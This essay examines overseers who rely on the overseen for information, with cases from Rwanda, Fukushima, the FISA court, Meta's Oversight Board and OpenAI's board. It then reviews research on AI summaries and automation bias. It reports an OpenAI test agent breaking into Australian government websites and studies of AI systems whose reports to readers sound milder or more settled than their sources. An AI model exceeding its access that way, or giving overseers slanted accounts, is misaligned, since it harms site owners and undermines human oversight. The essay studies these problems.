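The 15 member states of the UN Security Council decide whether to send peacekeepers, how many, and what they may do. The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, runs the missions and reports on them. In October 1993 the Council approved a force of about 2,500 for Rwanda, to help carry out a peace agreement between a government dominated by Hutu politicians and a mainly Tutsi rebel army. The force's Canadian commander, Roméo Dallaire, reported to the peacekeeping department in New York, which Kofi Annan headed. Officials there and in the Secretary-General's office prepared the information that the Council would receive.

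On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled that an informant inside a Hutu militia had been ordered to register all the Tutsi in Kigali. The informant suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them, and said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. Dallaire planned to seize the militia's weapons. The department replied that the seizure would exceed his mandate, and told him to take the information to Rwanda's president and the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States. It did not pass the cable to the Council.

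The killing, in which some 800,000 people died in about 100 days, began after someone shot down the president's plane on 6 April. Foreign embassies soon closed, so Council members without intelligence services of their own had to rely even more on the Secretariat. In *Eyewitness to a Genocide* (2002), Michael Barnett, a political scientist then working at the American mission to the UN, reconstructs what they heard. Secretariat officials spoke mainly of a renewed civil war and general chaos. Dallaire was reporting a campaign against Tutsi civilians and arguing that reinforcements could stop much of it, but the Council heard little of this. On 20 April the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, offered three options: a much larger force with power to compel the fighters to stop, a reduction to about 270 people, and complete withdrawal. The Council chose the reduction the next day.

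In December 1999, an independent inquiry commissioned by the UN and led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden, found that officials should have given the January cable the highest priority and shared it with the Council. Barnett goes further and holds the Secretariat partly responsible for the decision to withdraw. Colin Keating, the New Zealand ambassador who presided over the Council in April 1994, has said that better information might have changed the Council's course.

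Defenders of the Secretariat reply that the most influential governments did not want to know more. Three of them had received the January warning through their ambassadors. Belgium, which had lost ten soldiers on 7 April, was withdrawing its troops and urging others to do the same. The United States had lost 18 soldiers in Somalia the previous October and opposed a larger mission, although its own intelligence reports described the massacres.

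Later events support this reply. On 17 May, after weeks of newspaper reports of the slaughter, the Council authorised 5,500 troops. More than two months later the mission still had only about 550, because governments had offered so few. Carlsson's inquiry itself concluded that the UN had failed above all for lack of resources and political will. But governments' reluctance to send troops in June, when most of the victims were already dead, does not prove that nobody would have acted in January or early April. A public report of the January warning might also have made it more embarrassing to do nothing.

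Barnett treats the officials' silence and the members' indifference as compatible explanations. He thinks the officials expected the Council to refuse a stronger mission, feared that another failure like Somalia would damage peacekeeping, and shaped their advice accordingly. This is another example of Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, and it makes the officials' influence very hard to measure.

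In 2000, four years after the peacekeepers left Rwanda, a panel on UN peacekeeping led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi urged the Secretariat to tell the Security Council "what it needs to know, not what it wants to hear".

### Features the cases share

In Scotland, China and the Soviet Union, the deciding body began using an intermediary because it had more business than it could handle, and it gave up no formal power. The arrangement could remain harmless for decades. The intermediary's influence grew when someone gained control over who prepared the decisions, as the crown did in Scotland, or when the person entitled to decide was unable to, as in China under the boy emperors. In Rwanda it grew when other sources of information closed.

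The cases also show that agenda control and dependence on supplied information can occur separately. Members of the Scottish Parliament in 1621 knew what the Five Articles said, and Stalin's rivals understood what he was doing to them. They could check the facts but could not easily put an alternative to a vote they would win. In the Security Council, any member could propose a larger force, but some members lacked the facts that would have supported one. New Zealand depended on the Secretariat much more than the United States did, although both were members of the Council, so it can be misleading to call a whole body dependent.

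The Soviet Union is the clearest case of capture, though the Secretariat explains only part of it. Zhang effectively ruled China for a decade, but this arrangement did not outlast him. The Rwandan failure involved one mission over a few months, and nobody has shown that the Council's decisions on other conflicts were swayed in the same way.

All four cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often preparation turns into control. Secretariats that prepare honest papers attract less attention. The British Cabinet, for example, has relied on a secretariat for its agendas and minutes since 1916, and few people claim that it rules the ministers. To estimate how often secretariats take control, a researcher would need a list of them chosen without regard to how they turned out. Comparisons within a single case are more useful. The Lords of the Articles did much the same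 work in 1612 and 1663, and the difference lay mainly in who appointed them. In 1612 the estates altered the king's list, while in 1663 the king effectively chose the whole committee.

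## Overseers that relied on the overseen for their facts

The officials who kept the January cable from the Security Council were not under its scrutiny, but many overseers get their facts from the party they are supposed to check. That party usually knows more than they do and has its own reasons for slanting what it reports. When such an overseer has the wrong facts, the overseen party may have concealed something or made an honest mistake, or the overseer may never have asked. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, because penalties for lying won't prevent honest mistakes and a duty to answer truthfully doesn't help if the overseer never asks.

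### TEPCO and its regulators

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA's inspectors could visit the plant and read its maintenance records, but the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), wrote those records and calculated how high a tsunami the plant might face.

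TEPCO had abused this position before. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected its reactors for General Electric, wrote to the ministry that the company had covered up damage. Officials passed his name to TEPCO, and NISA took two years to announce 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection records. Inspectors could not have found the concealment by reading the same records more carefully. They needed people like Sugaoka to come forward, and giving TEPCO his name was likely to discourage others from doing so.

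The tsunami risk is a less simple case. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the defences were designed for about six. Managers asked a committee of civil engineers to study the method and did nothing else. They gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. But in 2009 TEPCO had told NISA of a lower estimate, about nine metres. That was still well above the defences, and NISA had not ordered any work. NISA would probably have responded the same way to an earlier warning of 15.7 metres.

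A commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the National Diet, and led by the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa interviewed more than 1,100 people and published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* in July 2012. It found that the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching ground level at the site could cut off all electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions. In the 1990s another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had decided that plants need not prepare for a long power failure, then asked the operators to write the justification. Common Dreams, in *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012), quotes the Diet commission's finding that regulators and managers "deliberately postponed decisions" or made ones that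 suited them.

The commissioners called this regulatory capture, and their evidence is stronger than most because they could show what the regulators knew, what they failed to order and whose convenience that served. It is less certain that different decisions would have prevented the meltdowns. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court, by three votes to one, rejected evacuees' claims against the state. The majority reasoned that a sea wall built to TEPCO's estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from more directions. The dissenting judge thought that watertight doors and similar measures could have kept the power on.

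Kurokawa also blamed national habits such as deference to authority. World Nuclear News, in *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*, reported that the commission had singled out no organisation and had faulted Japanese culture. That explanation is too general to help a regulator, and the commission's findings about NISA's place in government were more useful. In September 2012 the government replaced NISA with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry, with power to make existing plants meet new standards. This change addresses a regulator's unwillingness to act on what it knows, but does less to help it find a calculation that has been hidden from it.

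The commission had itself relied on TEPCO for information. Early in 2012 its members wanted to look for earthquake damage inside the first reactor building, but they gave up the visit after a TEPCO manager told them it was pitch dark. A year later the newspaper Asahi Shimbun revealed that the building had working lamps and that its cover let in daylight. Reviewers appointed by TEPCO concluded that the manager had been mistaken and had not lied. Either way, the commissioners did not find out whether there was damage, and they could have avoided depending on his word by taking torches.

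### A court that hears one side

The United States Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges, decides whether agencies may secretly monitor people they suspect of working for a foreign power. Usually only the government appears before the court, and the target seldom learns of the order. The judges and their legal staff can question the government's lawyers and demand changes. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported that about a quarter of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantially as a result. But he said the court had to rely on the government for the accuracy of its information. Judges can't notice a document that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has left in its files, even if they notice weak arguments in the application.

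Between October 2016 and June 2017, four judges in turn approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Republicans in Congress accused the FBI of misleading the judges, and the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, compared the applications with the underlying records. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) reports that his staff examined over a million documents and conducted more than 170 interviews. No judge could do that much checking for a single warrant. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications* reports that the review found 17 significant errors or omissions.

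Page had told the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) about some of his contacts with Russian intelligence officers, and the agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. The CIA informed the FBI of this in August 2016, two months before the first application, but the applications left it out, so the judges saw the contacts only as grounds for suspicion. The FBI also relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's opponents had paid for. In January 2017 agents interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted parts of those reports. Later applications described the source as truthful and omitted the contradictions.

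In June 2017 an FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an email from the CIA so that it appeared to deny that Page had been a source. He pleaded guilty in 2020. But three of the four applications had gone to the court before he altered the email. A government lawyer had asked about Page's relationship with the CIA in 2016, and an agent had wrongly answered that it was too old to matter, although the FBI's own files contained the truthful answer. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that the agents meant to mislead the court, but he did not find their explanations satisfactory.

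The inspector general next sampled 29 applications concerning other people in the United States. Gordon (2020) reports in Lawfare that supporting files were missing for four and that the other 25 contained errors or poorly supported facts. The Justice Department later told the court that only two of the errors in the sample were material and that neither invalidated an order. By that account, the FBI was careless in general and much worse in Page's case.

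The sample cannot fully support this comparison. FBI rules require agents to keep a document supporting each factual statement in an application, and the auditors checked statements against those documents, so an application that left out the CIA's message could pass perfectly. To find omissions, the auditors would have had to read the wider investigation file, as Horowitz's staff had done for Page.

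The director of the FBI ordered more than 40 corrective measures. One new form requires agents to give the government's lawyers any information that might weaken the case, which addresses omissions better than another check of footnotes would. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds 'material errors or omissions' in 2019 FISA applications* also reports a promised 50 per cent increase in oversight posts. In 2024 Congress required sworn statements of fact in applications and told the court to send renewals to the same judge where practicable. An oath makes it riskier to conceal something, and a judge who handled the first application may notice that the government's account has changed. Neither would help much with an agent who sincerely thinks a fact is irrelevant, and the judges still hear that fact only if somebody in government decides to mention it.

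### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions on what users may post. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its advice on policy does not. Its members can read public posts and hear from users, but they can't search Meta's systems, so they send the company questions, some of which it declines to answer. When Facebook asked the Board to review its January 2021 suspension of Trump's accounts, the Board sent 46 questions. The company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part.

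Members of Facebook's Oversight Board did not know how many prominent people the company treated differently. When a selected user's post seemed to break the rules, a system called cross-check sent it to extra reviewers, and the post often stayed up in the meantime. Facebook did not mention the system when it referred the Trump case to the Board. It did not disclose that cross-check covered Trump's accounts until the Board asked whether they had gone through ordinary moderation. The Board then recommended that Facebook explain cross-check to the public and publish the system's error rates. Facebook replied in June that it used the system for "a small number of decisions".

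In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, citing documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had copied. The Board demanded an explanation, and in a report that October it said Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming" and called the omission of cross-check from the Trump referral unacceptable. Facebook conceded that its description of cross-check as applying to a small number of decisions could mislead.

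The phrase may have been literally accurate, since 5.8 million people are a small share of Facebook's users and most of their posts break no rule. The employees who drafted the answer may also have known little about the system. But the leaked papers included a 2019 internal review that concluded the company was not doing what it said in public. Someone at Facebook knew enough to correct the impression, but the company did not do so until the newspaper had the documents. It is hard to call this an honest error by the company, whatever any one employee believed.

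The Board had asked a sensible question about one user and received a true answer. To learn how large the system was, it would have had to ask for the total, and most people who had never heard of cross-check would not think to do that. The safety board's members face the same problem when an item never reaches their agenda. A rule could require a company to volunteer anything material to a case it refers, but the company's own staff would still decide what was material.

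Facebook agreed to share documents and asked the Board for a full opinion on cross-check. The Board delivered the opinion in December 2022, after more than a year's work. It found that the system seemed designed more directly to serve business interests than to protect human rights, the purpose Meta had claimed for it. It also found that extra review took more than five days on average, while possibly harmful posts remained visible. The Board made 32 recommendations, and Meta said in March 2023 that it would adopt 26 of them fully or in part. Meta refused to label the protected accounts publicly. Public labels would have let outsiders count some of these accounts without asking Meta.

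### OpenAI's directors before November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was controlled by the board of a non-profit. The board had a duty to its mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit and no duty to maximise profit. On 17 November the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and five days later the company announced his return. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

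Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a May 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment vehicle carrying the company's name, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. These directors had other jobs and learned about the company mainly from its managers. They could also talk to employees and ask for papers, and doing so sometimes helped. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, Keach Hagey reports that Altman told the board a safety panel had approved three additions to the GPT-4 model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

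Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. OpenAI has said that his ownership of the fund was temporary and that he gained nothing from it. He gave up control of it in 2024. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the dismissal, responded to Toner by citing an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

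The summary explains why the directors acted but does not establish whether Altman had told them the things Toner listed. Most of Toner's claims are consistent with everything the lawyers concluded.

Witnesses have since addressed some of them under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its original mission. Toner repeated in May 2026 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, also a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release. The Khaleej Times's *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a neutral witness. Toner has no such tie,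 and their accounts agree on this point. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about the company's mission, so the verdict did not decide how candid Altman had been.

The directors' complaints probably describe more than one kind of fault. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview" built on a model from an existing series, and few people there expected it to become famous. Managers could honestly have thought it too minor for the board, and a written list of events that directors must be told about in advance would have prevented the dispute. An undisclosed interest is harder to excuse, because a chief executive already knows what he owns. If Hagey's account of the three approvals is right, somebody told the board something false that it could have checked against a document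 in an afternoon.

By autumn 2023 the directors had turned to other insiders for information. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified in 2025 that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He had drawn much of it from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and had not verified everything she told him. The directors had reduced some of their dependence on Altman by relying on two of his colleagues. When employees and investors demanded reasons for the dismissal, the board gave almost none in public, and its case rested partly on information from people who then signed the staff's letter asking for Altman's return.

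### The Medicare statistics portal

In Australia, AI companies did not have to tell any overseer when their agents broke into a computer system. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Australia had laws against computer intrusion but no AI regulator. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*.

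Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November 2026. The agent entered the site early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

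For nearly eight weeks OpenAI apparently did not notice what its agent had done, and for another four it knew but did not tell the government. Officials then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. Asked about the four-week delay at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had learned that it should report even partial information. The Straits Times also reports his apology in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Nobody has shown that the company intended to keep the breach secret, and it eventually reported it without being forced to, but it chose to wait. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes another incident from that summer, which the company did not disclose for weeks.

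Services Australia had its own server logs, so it did not depend on OpenAI for everything. Its analysts used the logs in September to check that the agent had done only what the company reported. The logs could presumably have revealed the intrusion in June if anyone had looked for it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email. A 2024 audit had rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

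OpenAI's account also reached the responsible minister. Its email reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or established ongoing access. Eight days later, a briefing for the minister gave the same reassurances in much the same order and called the incident "low impact". The agency's staff had been investigating for several days by then and may have had their own grounds for agreeing, but they were still checking the logs. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publicise the breach without the other's consent.

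The first official account later needed revision. In September ministers thought that the agent's contact with three other sites had been normal, but by October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. The company was still searching about 50 petabytes of records for further incidents, with help from its own AI models. Kwon told the inquiry that it had found no other incidents involving Australian sites. The government could search its own logs for traces, but it had no similar way to check what the agents had done elsewhere.

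On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that ministers "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another suggests protecting companies that report promptly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government also plans a regulator that could penalise firms for failing to report quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models.

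A reporting deadline could have removed most of the four weeks between OpenAI's record and its email. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before that, when the company had nothing to report because it had not looked. A deadline that runs from discovery may even give a company a reason to look less, unless the law also requires it to search. Independent testing might catch dangerous behaviour sooner, though testers would have to reproduce the conditions in which it occurs. Services Australia needed to read its own logs regardless of any duty on OpenAI. The government has not published the review's findings, so the public still does not know why the agency missed the intrusion.

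## Tests of AI summaries and of the people who read them

TEPCO had its own reasons for playing down the tsunami risk. An AI summariser may have no stake, but its summary can still sound milder, broader or more settled than its source. Researchers can measure these changes by comparing summaries with their sources. Whether the changes affect a decision depends on the reader. Most experiments on readers have used summaries or advice that the experimenters deliberately made one-sided or wrong.

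### Changes of tone, emphasis and scope

For *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters CNN and NPR. Another model labelled each text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86 per cent of cases. Reversals between positive and negative made up at most 4 per cent of any model's summaries. Nearly all the other changes were to or from neutral, such as a negative interview with a neutral summary.

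A changed label does not always mean that the summary distorted the review. In one example, a customer praises a tablet's apps, lists its faults and decides to return it. The labelling model called the review neutral and the summary negative, but the summary also mentions the return and seems fair. The rate also varied widely around the average, from 14.5 per cent for one model to 34.5 per cent for another on the same reviews. All four models were old or small even in 2025, so the average is a poor guide to current systems.

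Alessa and colleagues tested emphasis by splitting each text into thirds and using embeddings to compare each third with the summary. In 5.94 per cent of cases, the summary was markedly closer to the opening than to the middle. They treat this as undue weight, though many writers put the most important point first. It would matter for an incident report that doesn't mention the cracked axle until page three. The remedies they tried often made the problem worse. When they told one model to be an unbiased summariser of the reviews, the share of its summaries that favoured the opening rose from 7 to 23 per cent.

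Summaries can also broaden what a source claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied to a whole category without stating a quantity, put a finding in the present tense or recommended an action. One abstract concluded that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, although the abstract's conclusion had not mentioned safety.

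Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

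Peters and Chin-Yee report that the first three models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, a range that measures the excess over the 20 broad conclusions in the original abstracts. Asking for accuracy made all three worse. They recommend Claude models, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts, and this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. With 100 abstracts, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the model was faithful.

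Human experts' summaries of medical articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries than in these. However, Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change of tense the same as a new recommendation. A doctor who reads that surgery "is associated" with less cancer, where the abstract had "was associated", is probably not misled much. They also did not check whether the broader claims were true.

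*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) notes that people often prefer models' summaries to human ones and that some studies find fewer invented facts in the models' summaries. Both findings are compatible with those of Peters and Chin-Yee, because a summary can read well and invent nothing but still drop the "26 weeks" and the "young people" that readers needed to judge how far to trust the result.

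### Whether better models give clearer accounts

These faults do not necessarily disappear as models improve. Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the newer models they tested broadened conclusions more than the older ones did. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a study of openly available models, psychologists examined summaries of people's life stories. The summaries gave painful events too little emphasis and an overly positive tone, and larger models did not necessarily do better.

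The most recent evidence concerns reports on scientific literature. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from papers that a conference had just accepted and that appeared after the models' training, and he excluded those papers from the search. Each system gave an ordinary answer and, in a separate session with the same retrieved papers, a plain yes or no. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered "no" to 39 of the 40 questions in the yes-or-no sessions, but its ordinary answers made clear that nobody had studied the question for only three.

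The ordinary answers seldom said that someone had already done the work. More often they called the question open and then described related papers as having settled most of it. One question was whether a model could use a few of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol's answer began "Yes—substantially", though its separate verdict was no. The paper it cited had tested different privacy settings and used a much longer history for each person.

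All six systems had a gap of at least 30 percentage points between their rates of correct verdicts and clear answers. Zyskind then gave 22 models identical papers and found that the more capable ones reached better verdicts but had larger gaps. When a question had been studied and the systems had the paper that answered it, they said so clearly in 88 to 100 per cent of answers. The systems therefore failed mainly at reporting that something had not been done. An overseer who asks whether anyone has tested a safety claim could get a similarly reassuring answer even if no one has.

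Zyskind's standard for clarity, which two AI models applied, is strict. An answer could fail by dwelling on related work that a researcher would be glad to know about. His check of the cited papers is stronger evidence. In 43 cases a system described a paper as answering or nearly answering the question, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong. When Zyskind had the systems check the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34.

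One possible remedy is to build new answers from each system's separate verdict and its separate checks of the papers. When Zyskind did this, Astra's share of clear answers rose from 8 to 95 per cent. Telling the systems to begin with a verdict helped much less. In a test where all six read the same papers, it raised the share of clear answers from 52 to 63 per cent, because the paragraphs after the verdict still made the question sound half answered.

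### Overseeing research through a summary

An experiment from July 2026 tested how much a summary can convey to a reader who is less capable than its writer. The researchers had in mind a developer who must decide whether to release a new system based on 10,000 pieces of safety research produced by its AI agents. Nobody could read all of it, but an AI system could summarize it. The researchers assumed this system was not trying to deceive anyone, and warned that the method would not help if it was.

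The researchers used translation as a stand-in because they could score it exactly. They invented 48 languages, using both common and rare rules from real grammars. For each language, a strong model studied 100 translated phrases and wrote a short summary of the grammar. A weaker model, Gemma 3 12B, then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases. Both models had a glossary, so the summary only had to convey the grammar.

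Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the best summaries, which were 150 tokens long, or roughly 100 words. Gemma translated 43 per cent of phrases correctly with these summaries alone and 40 per cent with all 100 examples and no summary, a difference within the margin of error. With both, it translated 50 per cent correctly, so the summary was most useful to a reader who also had the examples.

Skill at the task did not guarantee a good summary. Opus 4.8 could translate 99 per cent of the phrases itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could translate 93 per cent, yet Sonnet's best summaries helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples. In one language the verb came last and a prefix marked objects that were animals. Opus's summary gave both rules correctly, but Sonnet's put the verb in the middle and described the prefix as marking the singular. Both summaries were tidy numbered lists, and a reader without the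 examples could not have told which was right. An overseer who chose a summariser for its skill at research could likewise get a poor summary.

Gemma also did better with Opus's summary than with the complete list of true rules. It still did better with the summary when the list contained only the rules that Opus had included, so the advantage came from the wording and not from leaving out confusing exceptions.

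Overseers more often check work than redo it, so the researchers also asked the weaker models to judge whether a translation was correct. Gemma did this better with a summary than with all 100 examples, and was right up to 77 per cent of the time. A still weaker model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gained nothing from a summary when translating, but with one it judged 64 per cent of translations correctly, compared with 51 per cent with the glossary alone and the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that a summary can help someone check work they could not do, although even Gemma, at its best, misjudged nearly a quarter of the translations.

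The best summary length depended on the task. Gemma's translations got worse when Opus's summaries grew well beyond 150 tokens, apparently because the extra words made the same rules harder to apply. Gemma's checking improved as summaries grew to about 300 tokens, then levelled off. A one-page limit may therefore suit a reader who has to act on a summary better than one who has to use it for auditing.

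The researchers also scrambled the word order in some of the examples. When half the examples were wrong, Opus often stated no fixed order, a sensible response to conflicting evidence, while Sonnet still stated one. Real research might be harder to summarize, because its mistakes are often biased in the same direction and so would not appear as conflicting evidence.

The scoring also favours common rules, because a summary that omits a rare exception loses points only on the few phrases that need it. Below 150 tokens, every model left some rules out. The rare case may be the one that matters most to the safety board. A summary could convey the general pattern of 10,000 incident reports very well but omit the only report of a new kind of brake failure.

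### How readers respond

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether a summary can sway people who have its sources in front of them. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results that stressed benefits, four that stressed harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, written from those results by a model instructed to mention only the benefits or only the harms. Xu and colleagues registered their main hypotheses in advance.

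The summaries contained only information already on the page, but they still changed opinions. On a six-point scale, people who saw a favourable summary rated the product or policy 0.38 points higher than people who saw no summary, and those who saw an unfavourable one rated it 0.40 points lower. Both effects were modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Unfavourable summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while favourable ones had no clear effect on either.

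Participants may have had a reason to change their views. A search engine's summary is normally presented as representative of the results, so they could have taken it as a sign of where the evidence pointed. They did not know that the experimenters had asked for a one-sided summary, so the experiment did not meet Kamenica's condition for harmless persuasion, which is that the decision-maker knows how the information came about. The experiment shows that a slanted summary can change people's views, but it did not measure how often real search summaries are slanted.

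Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle changed attitudes slightly but did not significantly change intentions or policy views. Order mattered much more in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026), which asked 278 people to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants read each product's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and then the other. They rated the product after each step.

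Wang and colleagues reversed the judgments in Amazon's own summaries by hand, for example by describing a camera's autofocus as slow instead of fast. On a five-point scale, a summary moved opinions towards its verdict by about 0.9 points when people saw it before the reviews and about 0.4 when they saw it afterwards. Negative summaries moved people more than positive ones. The reviews had much the same influence whether people saw them first or second, and when the summary and reviews disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews.

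The two experiments probably got different results on placement because Xu's participants could read the whole page in any order, while Wang's had to rate the product before they could see the next source. An overseer who reads the summary days before opening the file is more like Wang's participants. It is somewhat reassuring that reading even four reviews could undo much of a misleading first impression, but Wang's participants were required to read the reviews, whereas a busy official can stop at the summary.

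Participants ranked the reviews well above the summaries for helpfulness. In about 28 per cent of judgments, they ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had moved them more, while the reverse happened in about 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of summaries. But helpfulness differs from influence, and someone may change their mind because of a summary and still find the reviews more useful for confirming it. Even so, an official's assurance that she relies mainly on the file is weak evidence that she does.

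### Automation bias among professionals

Professionals might resist misleading advice better than shoppers do. Researchers have studied this mostly as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reviews earlier work on aviation, medicine and the military, which traces the tendency to how people divide their attention, since someone with several tasks has little attention left for a machine that seems to be working.

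*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

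These radiologists had the image in front of them and the training to read it, so they relied on the machine partly by choice. However, the figures overstate the harm from wrong advice because they compare it with right advice, which may itself have helped. A better comparison is with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without any.

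Experience usually helps people judge AI advice, but it has drawbacks. In a study of pathology, professionals with more experience relied less on an AI system's suggestions, while time pressure made people rely on them more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which reports the study, also warns that experienced staff may ignore good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the work of less experienced doctors but not that of specialists. Biased lists removed much of the less experienced doctors' gain.

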